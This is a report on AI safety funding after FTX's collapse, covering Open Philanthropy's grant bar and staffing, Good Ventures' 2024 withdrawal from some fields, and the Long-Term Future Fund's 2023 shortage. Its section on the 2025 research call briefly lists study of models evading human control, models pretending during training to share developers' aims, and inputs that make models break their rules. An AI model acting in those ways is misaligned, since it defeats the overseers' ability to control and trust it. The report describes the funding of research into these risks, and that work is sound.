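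Outsiders could not see the list, and several readers asked Karnofsky to publish the tiers. People from Lightcone and the research group Rethink Priorities offered to have their own results published. Others objected that readers would mistake a judgment of one grant for a judgment of a whole organisation, and that staff would need to contact the recipients of about 142 grants. A commenter from Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people to start charities, said the secrecy made the group more hesitant to start organisations that would need longtermist funding from Open Philanthropy than ones that could apply to GiveWell, a charity evaluator with published standards. An unclear bar may therefore have reduced the number of projects that Open Philanthropy could choose from.

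### Logarithmic returns: why plans to spend more came with a higher bar

At the end of 2022, Open Philanthropy also began reviewing how it divided money between global catastrophic risks and its other main area, global health and wellbeing, which includes animal welfare. Berger reported the outcome in March 2024. Before the collapse, Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund to eventually give away tens of billions of dollars, a forecast he called very wrong in hindsight. Losing the fund more than halved the money Open Philanthropy expected the field to receive.

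To work out what this meant for its own grants, Open Philanthropy assumed that returns are logarithmic, as it usually does when it lacks clear data. If F is a field's total funding, the good it does is k·ln(F), where the constant k reflects the field's importance. Each doubling of funding then adds the same amount of good, k·ln(2), whether the field grows from $10 million to $20 million or from $1 billion to $2 billion.

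The value of one more dollar is the derivative of this expression, k/F, so a 1 per cent fall in funding makes the next dollar about 1 per cent more valuable. If a field expects $1 billion and then loses a donor who would have provided $600 million, the value of the next dollar rises from k divided by 1 billion to k divided by 400 million, which is 2.5 times as much. The ratio is nearly the same for a grant of ordinary size. An extra $10 million adds about 0.010k when the field has $1 billion and about 0.025k when it has $400 million.

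This is a reason to move money into the field from other causes. It also implies a higher bar, as any fall in the money available does. Suppose Open Philanthropy, which provides the remaining $400 million, raises its spending to $600 million by taking money from other causes. It now spends 50 per cent more, but the field still has less than the original $1 billion. The marginal dollar is worth 1.67 times as much as it was, so Open Philanthropy should turn down some projects that would have received money before the other donor left.

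Open Philanthropy also had less to give because its own assets had fallen, but Berger expected that to affect global health more than work on catastrophic risks. Many global health projects are about equally cost-effective, so a slightly higher bar rules out a lot of them. Projects on catastrophic risks differ much more, and many of the best are far above any likely bar. Open Philanthropy roughly doubled its bar for global health and cut its annual support for charities recommended by GiveWell to $100 million. For catastrophic risks, it kept the higher bar from early 2023 but aimed to roughly double its spending over the next few years, if it could find enough good grants. Berger also wanted to avoid what he called the "rashness and profligacy" of some spending in the FTX years.

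The plan relied on growth in the field. Berger estimated that the pool of projects above the bar had been growing by around 50 per cent a year, though growth may have slowed recently. At 50 per cent a year, the pool would double in under two years, so Open Philanthropy could double its spending without lowering the bar.

The logarithmic curve is only a rule of thumb, and the answer depends on its shape. If there had been too few capable researchers to use FTX's later billions, the last of that money would have done very little good, and losing it would matter less than the formula implies. The value of k can also change. Berger wrote that rapid progress in AI had convinced him that avoiding bad outcomes was more important than he had thought, which would raise the value of AI safety grants even if no donor had disappeared.

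Thinking about marginal value in this way can also weaken other donors' incentive to give. One grantee later said anonymously that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave it $200,000 while it was discussing a grant with Open Philanthropy in late 2022 or early 2023. Open Philanthropy then offered the amount of the grantee's smaller budget, minus the $200,000. This was consistent with a view that more money for the group would fall below the bar. But it meant that the other fund's gift did not increase the group's total funding, and Open Philanthropy had $200,000 more to spend on its own priorities.

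An adviser to the Survival and Flourishing Fund suggested a compromise for such cases. If one funder wants a group to have $400,000 and another wants it to have $600,000, each pays half of its own figure, and the group receives $500,000.

### One grantmaker for technical research

Open Philanthropy's spending on catastrophic risks did not increase much in 2023, despite the plan to double it. Berger explained that the expansion that year came more from hiring than from grants. Between 2019 and 2022, grants in this area had grown more than sevenfold while programme staff had only doubled, so each staff member was handling at least three and a half times as much money. Berger concluded that he had hired too slowly, and that Open Philanthropy lacked the people to pursue all the opportunities that public interest in AI had created.

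The shortage was worst in technical AI safety. In 2023 Ajeya Cotra, who had begun making grants in that area in November 2022, wrote that she was the only person at Open Philanthropy who worked mainly on funding technical research. She had no team and expected one person to join in October. Claire Zabel's team funded some training, but a proposal for a new technical research organisation would go to Cotra. One reader recalled that Daniel Dewey had held a similar post for several years but had left by May 2021.

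FTX's collapse made the shortage worse. Cotra spent her first few months working full time on applications from people who had lost FTX funding, mostly academics. After that, she spent much of her time renewing existing grants and considering projects that Open Philanthropy's advisers recommended. She held no open call for technical proposals because she could not have kept up with the applications.

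New organisations had particular difficulty getting funded. Open Philanthropy had found that start-up grants to young founders often led to complications that grants to academics did not, and it set a higher bar for paying people to found an organisation than for supporting the same people through a doctorate or a change of career. Senior staff had not had time to agree a general policy on such grants, so Cotra had to think through each one from scratch, and founders waited longer as a result.

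In 2024 a reader of Berger's review called the plan to double spending "wildly conservative". The reader estimated that Open Philanthropy spent at most $150 million a year on AI risk, less than 1 per cent of the $20 billion or more that it might eventually have available to give. Meanwhile, many forecasters expected AI to match human abilities within ten years. An Open Philanthropy employee replied that spending was low mainly because, at least for the time being, the organisation had too few staff. It was trying hard to hire but had found fewer qualified candidates for its AI jobs than it wanted.

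In autumn 2023, Open Philanthropy began a large recruitment round that planned to hire 10 to 15 people across its work on catastrophic risks, but technical AI safety remained hard to staff. During 2024, Cotra decided to concentrate on tracking AI's abilities and planning for rapid progress. Open Philanthropy looked outside for a senior person with long experience in technical AI safety to take over the grants, but didn't find one. Peter Favaloro took on the work in late 2024, according to Berger. Open Philanthropy had also recognised early that AI information security, which includes protecting AI models from theft, was important, but for years nobody there had clear responsibility for it.

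### Where the 2024 money went

About half of the roughly $50 million that Open Philanthropy committed to technical projects in 2024 went to better benchmarks for language model agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for measuring what an AI system can do. Berger reported that the American and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of these benchmarks to check whether AI could help carry out cyberattacks or cause a pandemic.

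The share was even larger in the outside count of the public database in October 2024, where 68 per cent of the $28 million in technical grants, about $19 million, was classed as evaluations and benchmarks. Interpretability (the study of how models work internally), robustness, the alignment of AI with human values and several other fields shared the remaining $9 million. By the same count, technical funding excluding evaluations had fallen by about 80 per cent since 2022.

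That figure probably overstates the fall, because the count missed many 2024 grants. If about $25 million of the full-year total went to other technical work, the drop from 2022 was nearer 45 per cent. This correction is rough because the two figures use different categories, but it still leaves a large decline at a time when Open Philanthropy had named AI safety a top priority.

The person who made the count also worried that evaluations would show when dangerous systems had arrived without preventing anyone from building them. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker agreed that evaluations don't themselves make AI safer, but replied that clear evidence of what models can do, and of how fast they are improving, could persuade people to put more effort into safeguards. Evaluations only help in this way if companies or governments act on the results.

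The emphasis on benchmarks may also have had a practical cause. Most of the evaluation grants came from a call for benchmark proposals that Open Philanthropy issued in late 2023, when it had no general call for technical research. A researcher with an idea for a benchmark could apply, while one with an idea in interpretability needed an existing grant or an introduction. The 2024 grants are therefore weak evidence about which research Open Philanthropy valued most.

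### The call for research in 2025

In February 2025 Open Philanthropy opened a broad call for technical work, *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), which offered roughly $40 million over five months. That was about $8 million a month, nearly twice the average rate of its technical grants in 2024. Most grants would be between $50,000 and $5 million. They could pay for anything from computing costs to a new research organisation, though new organisations would again face a higher bar.

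The call covered 21 research areas in five groups. One group covered finding inputs that make a model break its developers' rules and testing whether people can keep control of a model that is trying to evade them. Another covered deceptive behaviour, such as a model pretending during training to share its developers' aims. The others covered looking inside models, building theories that predict how models will behave, and less conventional approaches. Open Philanthropy was especially eager to fund about eight of the areas. It set a high bar for three: more transparent types of model, conceptual work on the risks, and entirely new plans for aligning AI far more capable than people.

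Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its list of research areas favoured subjects its evaluators knew, and did not present the list as the most important research in the field. A shortage of grantmakers can therefore affect which research gets money as well as how much. For example, a funder with nobody who can judge a theoretical proposal may reject it even when money is available.

Open Philanthropy designed the application process to save time for applicants and grantmakers. Researchers began with a 300-word summary, and Open Philanthropy aimed to reply within two weeks and decide about two months after the first application. *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP* encouraged people to apply even if they were unsure whether their project fitted. Open Philanthropy wanted to learn how much demand there was for funding, which had been hard to judge when it relied on renewals and recommendations.

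### Was the shortage of staff the real limit?

A lack of money is a weak explanation for the slow spending in 2023 and 2024, because Open Philanthropy still planned to double its grants for catastrophic risks despite having less money than in 2021. Good Ventures' decision to leave some fields in 2024 was a separate matter. A shortage of good projects is a more serious rival explanation, and some of the evidence for it came from Open Philanthropy's own staff.

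A few months before the call opened, Favaloro agreed with a critic that a lack of grantmakers had limited technical grants too much over the previous year or two. But he said his colleagues had looked for opportunities they were missing and were "somewhat surprised" by how few excellent projects were ready to start. If he was right, doubling the staff in 2023 would not have doubled the number of good grants, at least not immediately.

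However, a shortage of grantmakers can cause a shortage of ready projects. Preparing a proposal takes weeks, and few researchers will plan a new organisation for a funder that has no open call and is known to be slow. Cotra had wanted to tell researchers which topics seemed most important and encourage them to work on those, but she had little spare time. If too few grantmakers caused the shortage of projects, the missing projects might have appeared a year or two after Open Philanthropy hired more people. Favaloro's remark is better evidence that few finished proposals were waiting than that few researchers could have written one.

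In March 2025, Berger said that technical spending had been slow in 2024 because senior people were hard to hire and earlier grants had been disappointing. He also thought that Open Philanthropy had been slow to notice how progress in AI was changing the value of the work. Researchers could now run experiments on capable models to test risks they could previously discuss only in theory.

These two reasons are connected, since an organisation disappointed with a field has less reason to recruit for it. Open Philanthropy as a whole grew from just over 100 people to nearly 150 during 2024, so it could hire. That suggests technical AI safety had so few grantmakers partly because it was a low priority. This can't be the whole reason, because Open Philanthropy did search for a senior specialist and failed to find one. Berger had pointed out a year earlier that there were few experienced people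 to recruit because other funders had neglected catastrophic risks.

Spending rose rapidly in 2025, after the team had grown. But by then Open Philanthropy also thought more highly of technical research, and better models were available to experiment on, so it isn't possible to tell from the increase which of these changes mattered most.

Some critics doubted that the number of staff had to limit spending. In 2024, when the staff member blamed low spending on a lack of people, a commenter replied that Open Philanthropy could instead approve more dollars per hour of staff time. Its history suggests this was possible, since the money per staff member had more than tripled between 2019 and 2022. The Future Fund had also saved time by letting outsiders recommend grants, and in 2026 Coefficient Giving found ways to approve grants faster.

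The drawback is that grantmakers check each project less thoroughly. That matters little when renewing a grant to a group with a good record, but much more when funding a new organisation with inexperienced founders. Open Philanthropy was also trying to avoid the careless spending of the FTX years, so it was reluctant to approve grants more quickly while raising its standards. At the rate Muehlhauser later expected of a new grantmaker, fewer than two people could have granted the entire 2024 total for technical research. The very small team therefore plausibly limited spending, and even one or two more people could have made a large difference.

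### Criticism of how grantmakers judge proposals

In June 2025 the head of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington advocacy group, also criticized the quality of AI safety funders' decisions, arguing that they relied too much on intuition. Several of them had rejected CAIP's applications, and it had run out of money. In its rejection letter, Open Philanthropy praised CAIP's policy ideas but doubted its political skill and lobbying record, without giving scores or targets. CAIP's head wrote that he had never known how many meetings, press mentions or changes to draft laws a funder would expect for $2 million.

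He had spent five years helping to run grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 American counties. Judges scored each application against a published list of criteria. For example, a housing programme could earn up to three points for enrolling its clients in health insurance and up to eight for providing as many flats as it had promised. Everyone could see the final ranking. He wanted AI safety funders to publish similar lists of weighted criteria and explain in writing whenever they overrode the total score.

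Open Philanthropy published criteria for AI policy grants, including an applicant's past results, strategic judgment and value for money, but it weighed them as a whole. One grantmaker told CAIP's head that if applicants were scored, they would pursue a high score instead of the goal, perhaps by arranging hundreds of meetings with unimportant congressional staff. CAIP's head answered that a funder could also score the quality of the meetings, and that letting the grantmaker make the final decision would discourage cheating.

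Scores would make decisions more consistent and easier to challenge, but not necessarily more accurate, a weakness in his argument that he partly acknowledged. He thought that grantmakers in AI policy had little chance to learn from results, because the main outcome is whether a catastrophe happens, whereas a funder of malaria programmes can see whether infections fall and learn which grants worked. But if grantmakers don't know which activities reduce the risk, they can't know how many points to give them. Karnofsky distrusted numerical estimates of risk reduction because of the same lack of reliable measurements.

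Better explanations could still help applicants. Apart Research, an AI safety research group, attributed its last-minute search for money partly to limited contact with Open Philanthropy, and said it had missed the chance to respond to the funder's doubts. Too few staff could explain the limited contact as much as poor methods could, because a grantmaker with no spare time can't discuss rejections.

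CAIP's head estimated that designing and explaining formal criteria would cost Open Philanthropy at least $600,000 a year, enough for two full-time employees. For an organisation so short of grantmakers, losing the grants that those two people might otherwise have made could matter more than the money. In response to the shortage, he argued that AI safety funders recruited from too small a circle. He checked the public career histories of AI safety grantmakers at five large funders and found none who had worked on grants at a traditional foundation. Many people in Washington with political or charitable experience had lost their jobs in the federal cuts of 2025, and he urged funders to hire at least ten people with each kind of experience.

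That might have relieved the shortage in AI policy, where knowledge of Congress is valuable. It would have helped Cotra and Favaloro less, because judging a proposal in interpretability or AI control requires someone who understands the research, and such people could also work as researchers.

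## Good Ventures' 2024 withdrawal from some fields: what a donor is willing to fund

In June 2024, while Open Philanthropy was trying to spend more on AI safety, its main funder, Good Ventures, narrowed what it would fund. Good Ventures announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes", which made up less than 5 per cent of its yearly giving and less than 10 per cent of any one focus area, and would stop entering new causes by default. It still planned to give more each year to the fields it kept.

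The sums were small for Good Ventures. Oliver Habryka of Lightcone put its yearly giving on Open Philanthropy's advice at about $600 million, so 5 per cent would be $30 million across all causes. A shortage of money does not explain the decision, and Good Ventures wrote that it was not a judgment on the grantees' work. It also wrote that Open Philanthropy's staff had not made the decision, and that it very likely meant passing up significant opportunities to do good.

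### Which fields Good Ventures left

Good Ventures did not publish a list, but people who dealt with it named several fields:

- Digital minds, which is research on whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally. Berger gave this as an example of a new area that Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore and Good Ventures did not plan to fund.
- Building the rationality community, a network of people who try to reason better about difficult questions and who took up AI risk early. According to Lightcone Infrastructure, Good Ventures would reject groups that did almost any of this work, even as a small part of their activities.
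- Some right-of-centre advocacy on AI policy. Luke Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, in *lukeprog's quick takes*, confirmed in late 2024 that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for it.
- Farmed invertebrates and wild animals, which have nothing to do with AI. A reply to the forum question *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures…* reported that this money had supported much of the work of the research group Rethink Priorities. The writer guessed that the group had also lost significant funding for research on digital sentience.

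### How Lightcone lost its funding

Lightcone's funding from Open Philanthropy began to fall before the announcement. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* describes two grants totalling $4.5 million over two years, for work that included Lightcone's offices and its forum LessWrong. *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) lists later grants totalling $2.96 million over two years, about a third less. Of this, $2.59 million was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects. The other $370,000 was an "exit grant" for everything else Lightcone did.

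Habryka applied for that funding in about spring 2023. By his account, Open Philanthropy took six months, never asked how much he needed, and then told him it would support only LessWrong. Largely because of the cut, he stopped working on Lightspeed Grants, a system meant to help new donors distribute money to important causes. One reader thought that Jaan Tallinn, whose giving Lightcone was already helping to organise, was the natural person to pay for such a project. But Dustin Moskovitz, who also wanted the field to have more donors, told Habryka that he regretted the lost time and accepted much of the responsibility.

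By late 2024 Good Ventures would not accept any recommendation to fund Lightcone, including for LessWrong. Habryka believed that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety staff still thought LessWrong well worth funding. Open Philanthropy's surveys give some support for his view. In 2020 it asked people doing good work in its priority areas what had helped them, and weighted each answer by how much it expected from that person's work. LessWrong had cost $46 per point of weighted impact, against $88 for 80,000 Hours and $223 for the Centre for Effective Altruism and its forum.

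In a similar survey in 2023, respondents mentioned LessWrong about 40 times and Lightcone's other work about 15 times. They mentioned 80,000 Hours 125 times, but it had spent more than twice as much as Lightcone. These results make it less likely that LessWrong lost its grants because it was poor value, though Habryka picked them for a fundraising appeal and Open Philanthropy treated them as only one of many considerations.

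The 2023 exit grant is harder to explain. Habryka thinks Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation sometime between mid-2023 and early 2024, around the time of that decision. But Open Philanthropy had raised its bar for grants a few months earlier, and its staff may have thought less of Lightcone's other projects than of LessWrong.

Lightcone has since relied mostly on private donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund could not fill the gap, partly because about half of its evaluators usually had to abstain from judging Lightcone. In late 2025 Habryka expected to shut Lightcone down if it raised less than $1.4 million for 2026. By June 2026 Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1,457,155 towards a $2 million goal.

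### Moskovitz's reasons

Good Ventures employs no full-time staff and relies on Open Philanthropy and GiveWell for research and recommendations, but its leaders still have to understand and answer for what they fund. The announcement said that working in so many fields had "stretched us too thin".

Moskovitz explained this at length in the online discussion that followed. He later deleted his account, so his comments now appear as anonymous. Habryka had guessed that Moskovitz and Cari Tuna objected mainly to work that could hurt their reputation, or that was "weird" in ways that might cause them other problems. Moskovitz at first called this basically right and added that such work also harmed the wider movement. For example, research on digital minds might make people think that AI safety was about machines becoming conscious, as in the *Terminator* films.

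He withdrew that comment when readers took it to be only about publicity. "PR risk", he wrote, was "an unnecessarily narrow mental frame". He was also short of energy, attention and political influence, which he considered "more finite than capital". He asked people to quote him instead of paraphrasing.

Moskovitz's examples show that his willingness to accept trouble over a cause depended on how strongly he believed in it. His national political work that year, a sideline he thought arguably fell outside effective altruism, made him anxious about retaliation, but he was convinced of its value. Insect welfare cost little money, but even after long thought he was not convinced that it should come before the welfare of chickens, cows and pigs. Good Ventures concentrated its cuts on work that combined "low conviction" with a high potential for trouble.

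Moskovitz had also learned that the public would hold him responsible for grants he had not chosen. In 2019 Good Ventures supported a group that later backed Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney, in work unrelated to the grant. Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin, but many people in the city blamed him for Boudin's rise, and a public correction helped only a little. He had once suggested giving a large endowment to an independent grantmaker, which could fund unusual projects without involving him. His team said critics would still trace the money back to him, and he came to agree.

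Good Ventures had first tried to deal with troublesome grants individually. Moskovitz found that he could not predict a grant's later problems well enough when it was made, and he did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgment enough either. Excluding whole fields was cruder but took less of his time. He accepted that some valuable work could lose funding and said he preferred that to continuing as before.

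Some evidence supports Moskovitz's claim that bad publicity was not the whole reason. As one reader pointed out, most of the hostile press about effective altruism concerned FTX, billionaire philanthropy and AI risk itself, yet Good Ventures was increasing its support for AI safety, so a donor who cared only about publicity would have made different cuts. Moskovitz agreed that there would still be plenty of criticism but thought that funding fewer fields would attract less of it.

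Moskovitz hoped that other donors would take over the fields he left and help defend them. Another reader doubted that this would protect him, because with more donors, nobody can stop a grant that embarrasses the whole movement, and FTX's spending had already damaged Open Philanthropy's image. Moskovitz conceded that having a second large foundation had not protected him, because outsiders saw him as another follower of Sam Bankman-Fried's ideas. Sharing a field may therefore save each donor time but not protect their reputations.

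### The charge of undue influence

Critics objected to Good Ventures' funding of AI policy work for different reasons. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was helping to fund fellows working on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics said that a single billionaire's foundation had too much influence over AI policy, that it directed attention towards speculative catastrophes and away from present harms, and that the resulting rules might suit the largest AI companies. Some later added that the funders stood to gain if Anthropic's share price rose.

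Muehlhauser replied for Open Philanthropy in 2024 that almost all the American policy work it funded was nonpartisan or bipartisan. Horizon's fellows and many other grantees regularly worked with Republicans. Muehlhauser also posted a colleague's list of times Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees had criticised leading AI companies, although the first version included two journalists whose publication Open Philanthropy had never funded. Other donors that Open Philanthropy advised made their own decisions and declined most of its recommendations.

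These replies answer the accusations of partisanship and loyalty to companies better than the concern about concentrated funding. A foundation can support people with many different opinions and still have great power over which organisations exist. Coefficient Giving largely agreed with its critics on this point in October 2025, writing that it and Good Ventures supplied a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropy and that other funders could correct their blind spots.

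Muehlhauser acknowledged that most people working on AI policy were personally left of centre, so he considered work with conservative audiences especially urgent. If Good Ventures, the largest donor, avoided some conservative groups, the field would look more partisan unless other donors funded them.

### Habryka's account and Open Philanthropy's reply

In the podcast episode *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (Aceso Under Glass, 2025), Habryka argued that the effects went far beyond the fields that Good Ventures had formally left. He thought a project had to be obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. A strong project whose risks took an hour to explain might therefore never reach the donor. The hosts acknowledged that the episode was one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to record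 its own episode but sent a written response, which the hosts read at the end.

In the comments on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, a reader objected that Habryka had reduced Moskovitz's reasons to concern about reputation, an explanation Moskovitz had repeatedly called too narrow. Habryka replied that Moskovitz had objected to particular misreadings but confirmed the broad picture. The difference matters little to a grantee, because whether the donor fears bad press or dislikes having to answer for the grant, the refusal is unrelated to the quality of the work.

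Habryka also worried that, because Open Philanthropy needs Good Ventures' confidence, its staff might gradually lower their estimates of projects that Moskovitz disliked, and that outsiders might mistake those low estimates for independent judgments. He had predicted in 2024 that staff would no longer be able to fund a "non-trivial" part of their most valuable grants. The funders' side accepted that description but said that whether the change was huge was a matter of opinion. Berger had already warned that Open Philanthropy would set a higher bar for grants that might take up Good Ventures' limited attention.

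Habryka and Muehlhauser disagreed about whether money or good projects were scarce in conservative policy work. Habryka had heard that Open Philanthropy would avoid anything even slightly right of centre. Muehlhauser replied that the real limits were fuzzy and much narrower, and that he regularly recommended conservative groups to other donors. He said millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for them. His team had searched for years and found few groups that met its bar, so he thought the shortage was of good projects.

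Habryka answered that Muehlhauser did not know most of the people who could do this work, partly because of Good Ventures' earlier choices. As with the slow technical grants of 2023, people who expect a refusal may never found an organisation. Muehlhauser knew of the proposals and the available money, so his account is better evidence on whether existing groups could find funding. But we cannot tell from it how many groups would have formed if Good Ventures had been open to funding them all along.

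They also disagreed about how much the other donors mattered. Habryka estimated that Good Ventures supplied at least 95 per cent of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. When Muehlhauser pointed to a large pooled fund, Habryka calculated that it contained about $20 million a year from other donors. He gave Open Philanthropy half the credit for attracting that money, or $10 million a year, which was less than 2 per cent of Good Ventures' $600 million. His 95 per cent estimate covered all causes, and he accepted that the share could be much lower in AI policy, where the disagreement about conservative groups had started.

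### The update of October 2025

Good Ventures relaxed some of its limits after about 16 months. On 1 October 2025, Berger wrote that Good Ventures was open to recommendations on digital minds, though Open Philanthropy had not decided whether to hold a public call for proposals. Good Ventures would also consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and a few smaller areas, such as research on humanity's long-term future. It would judge these grants case by case until it had clearer rules.

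Berger did not think the change was very large in practice, because Open Philanthropy could by then send more projects to other donors. He had described working with other donors as a major new direction in 2024, when early efforts were going surprisingly well and Good Ventures was approaching the rate of giving its founders wanted. The update did not mention the rationality community, invertebrates or wild animals. In an appeal later that autumn, Habryka still wrote that political and institutional constraints kept most large funders from supporting Lightcone.

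The reversal on digital minds suggests that the 2024 limits were not fixed principles. Moskovitz had already said in 2024 that he considered digital minds a proper moral concern and hoped someone else would fund research on them. But research groups had to plan for more than a year without knowing that he would change his mind, and case-by-case decisions still left them unsure what he would support.

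### Why other donors' money became more valuable

When a large donor refuses to fund some kinds of work, good projects of those kinds are left for other donors. Suppose Good Ventures funds only projects that do at least 4 units of good per dollar, and has already funded all of those it is willing to support. Another donor with the same preferences can then do only about 4 units of good per dollar. But a project that would do 10 units per dollar may still need money if Good Ventures won't consider it. A donor who funds that project does 2.5 times as much good per dollar. This advantage shrinks as more donors fund the best of the neglected projects.

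Other donors can also let Good Ventures give more. Many of its leading grantees want less than half of their money to come from any single source, so $1 from someone else can let them accept about $1 more from Good Ventures. Suppose such a group produces 6 units of good per dollar and Good Ventures' marginal grant produces 4. The new donor's dollar produces 6 units, and moving a Good Ventures dollar from the marginal grant to the group adds 2, for a total of 8, or twice what a dollar produces in the marginal grant. The two dollars together produce 12 units, but 4 of those shouldn't be counted because Good Ventures' dollar would have produced them anyway.

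Policy groups have a further reason to want several donors. European officials may listen more readily to a group with European funders, and conservative politicians to one with conservative funders. In these cases, money from those funders can achieve things that Good Ventures' money can't, even if Good Ventures is willing to give it.

Coefficient Giving used such arguments in its appeal of 2 October 2025, the day after Berger's update. It claimed that donors it advised could typically do two to five times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. It gave four reasons but no calculation or list of the grants it had compared. Two of the reasons, Good Ventures' limits and the need for varied donors, support a ratio above one. The third, that new funders might notice what Open Philanthropy had missed, is plausible, but nobody can quantify it in advance. The fourth,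 that AI safety as a whole had too little money, makes every grant in the field more valuable, including Good Ventures' own, so it can't explain why an outside donor's dollar would do more.

The comparison also favors new donors, because it sets some of the best projects available to a well-advised new donor against the weakest that Good Ventures still funds. The estimate therefore does not imply that outside donors would do better than Good Ventures' average grant. It is also weak evidence of how well a new donor would do without such advice, or after many other new donors had already given.

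Coefficient Giving had an interest in a high figure, because more clients would give its staff influence over more money and relieve the pressure on Good Ventures, its main funder. The appeal invited people giving at least $250,000 a year to contact its partnerships team, which already advised more than 20 donors on AI safety. But the appeal also recommended two independent advisers, Longview and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, and the estimate was awkward for Good Ventures because it implied that Good Ventures was passing over better grants than some it made. A ratio of around two seems easy to believe for carefully chosen grants, but a ratio of five would require more evidence than Coefficient Giving published.

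Some groups now cite such referrals when they raise money. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) told donors that Longview and Coefficient Giving had both assessed the group, which studies how society should prepare for advanced AI, and were recommending it to people in their networks. In 2024, a forum reader had suggested that donors move much, but not all, of their giving to work that Good Ventures refused to fund because of its own preferences. The reader thought it seemed unfair to leave Good Ventures to pay for everything it was willing to support.

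## The Long-Term Future Fund: individual donors and small grants after FTX

Donors who wanted to support AI safety without choosing projects themselves could give to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made small grants to individuals and new projects from 2017 to 2026. It also funded work to reduce the risk of engineered pandemics and other catastrophes, but in its last years it paid mostly for work on AI. The LTFF was one of four funds at EA Funds, which collects donations from the public. After FTX failed, the LTFF received more good applications than before and had less money to fund them.

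### Small grants from part-time grantmakers

Anyone could apply to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) at any time, without an introduction. It paid $23,544 for 12 episodes of a podcast about AI risk, $200,000 for computing and stipends at a new research group in Cambridge, and $316,000 for an early round of the training programme MATS. *A qualitative case for LTFF*, by the fund's managers, argues that the field needs a funder that can judge inexperienced researchers outside major institutions and help people change careers. Between March 2022 and March 2023, the fund received 878 applications and accepted 263, with an average grant of about $34,600, according to Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh, who helped to run it.

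Most of the fund's managers worked elsewhere in the field and assessed grants in their spare time. In a question-and-answer session, the Long-Term Future Fund (2023) estimated that it made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff. Open Philanthropy's community-building team made perhaps 350 to 450 with seven or eight people, so the fund made roughly three times as many grants per person.

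The fund still moved little money for the staff time it took. At its average grant size, it handled about $6 million a year per full-time post, less than a fifth of what Muehlhauser expected from a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving. A large funder short of staff therefore has good reason to leave small grants to others.

Ordinary donors had never fully paid for this work. In EA Funds' grant report *December 2021*, the fund already expected small donations to be insufficient and larger funders to supply most of its money. Open Philanthropy provided 40 per cent of the LTFF's funding in 2022.

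### The shortage of 2023

Open Philanthropy had supported the LTFF through fixed grants, and the fund's chair, Asya Bergal, also worked for Open Philanthropy. After FTX failed, both organisations wanted to be more independent of each other. Small projects would then depend less on a single funder, people might feel freer to disagree with Open Philanthropy, and each organisation would be less exposed to the other's mistakes.

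In August 2023, Parikh's *EA Funds organisational update* announced that Bergal would step down and that Open Philanthropy would replace its fixed grant with a matching offer. For six months, Open Philanthropy would give $2 for every $1 others donated, up to $3.5 million. The offer excluded gifts from the field's largest donors because the funder wanted the fund to find new supporters.

The managers thought the LTFF could spend $1 million a month on projects above its funding bar, but they expected the public to give only about $120,000 a month. In a 13 September update to their appeal, Linch Zhang and Parikh (2023) reported that gifts and firm promises had reached about $1.1 million. With the match, the fund could spend about $550,000 a month for six months, $450,000 a month short of the $1 million.

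The table compares these figures with 2022, when EA Funds paid out about $12 million through the LTFF. The 2022 column assumes that Open Philanthropy's 40 per cent share applies to that sum.

| Thousands of dollars a month | 2022 | Forecast, August 2023 | Position, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 400 | 240 | 367 |
| All other donors | 600 | 120 | 183 |
| Total | 1,000 | 360 | 550 |
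| Gap below $1 million | 0 | 640 | 450 |

On these rough figures, lower support from Open Philanthropy accounted for about a quarter of the gap forecast in August, and lower support from other donors accounted for the rest. The other donors in 2022 probably included some institutions, so the fall in their support does not measure how much ordinary people cut their giving.

Because of the gap, the LTFF would reject proposals it considered worthwhile, but it was not close to running out of money. Zhang wrote in September that the fund was no longer "very funding constrained" for the next six months, although it could still use more money.

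Donors then gave much more than the managers had forecast. By 21 December they had given the $1.75 million in eligible gifts needed to claim the whole match, or about $440,000 a month over four months. Together with Open Philanthropy's $3.5 million, this covered most of the $6 million the fund had wanted for grants over six months. Parikh estimated that EA Funds had been spending about 100 times as much effort on assessing grants as on fundraising, so too little fundraising may have caused part of the shortage.

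### Which proposals the fund turned down

One manager investigated each application and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average passed a threshold. Before November 2022 the threshold was about 2.0. The managers raised it to 2.5 after FTX failed, and to 2.9 by August 2023.

The threshold rose partly because the LTFF had less money and partly because it was receiving more good applications. Zhang and Parikh estimated that the fund could now spend $7.5 million in six months at the old threshold of 2.0. Before FTX failed, it had never done so because too few applications were that good. Some of the new demand came from the field's training programmes. Oliver Habryka, a fund manager and the head of Lightcone, reported that many MATS participants were asking for money to continue their research, and that their applications were better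 than usual.

To show donors what their money would buy, the managers wrote fictional proposals that resembled real ones. With $1 million for six months, the fund would pay $7,500 for a physics doctoral student to spend four months moving into AI safety. With $5 million, it could also pay $75,000 for a recent graduate to work with a senior researcher on safety tests. With $10 million, it would also send a student to a conference to present a paper that the managers did not find particularly useful.

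In November 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund published ten more examples, this time based on the most promising applications it had just turned down for lack of money. Together they asked for $467,000. They included:

- $50,000 for a software engineer with seven years' experience to retrain for technical AI safety over six months
- $100,000 for a doctoral student to finish a degree while working on how AI systems learn goals from incomplete information
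- $50,000 for nine months of research on detecting lies by language models
- $10,000 for a British policy researcher to hire an immigration lawyer, because most national security jobs in the US government require permanent residence.

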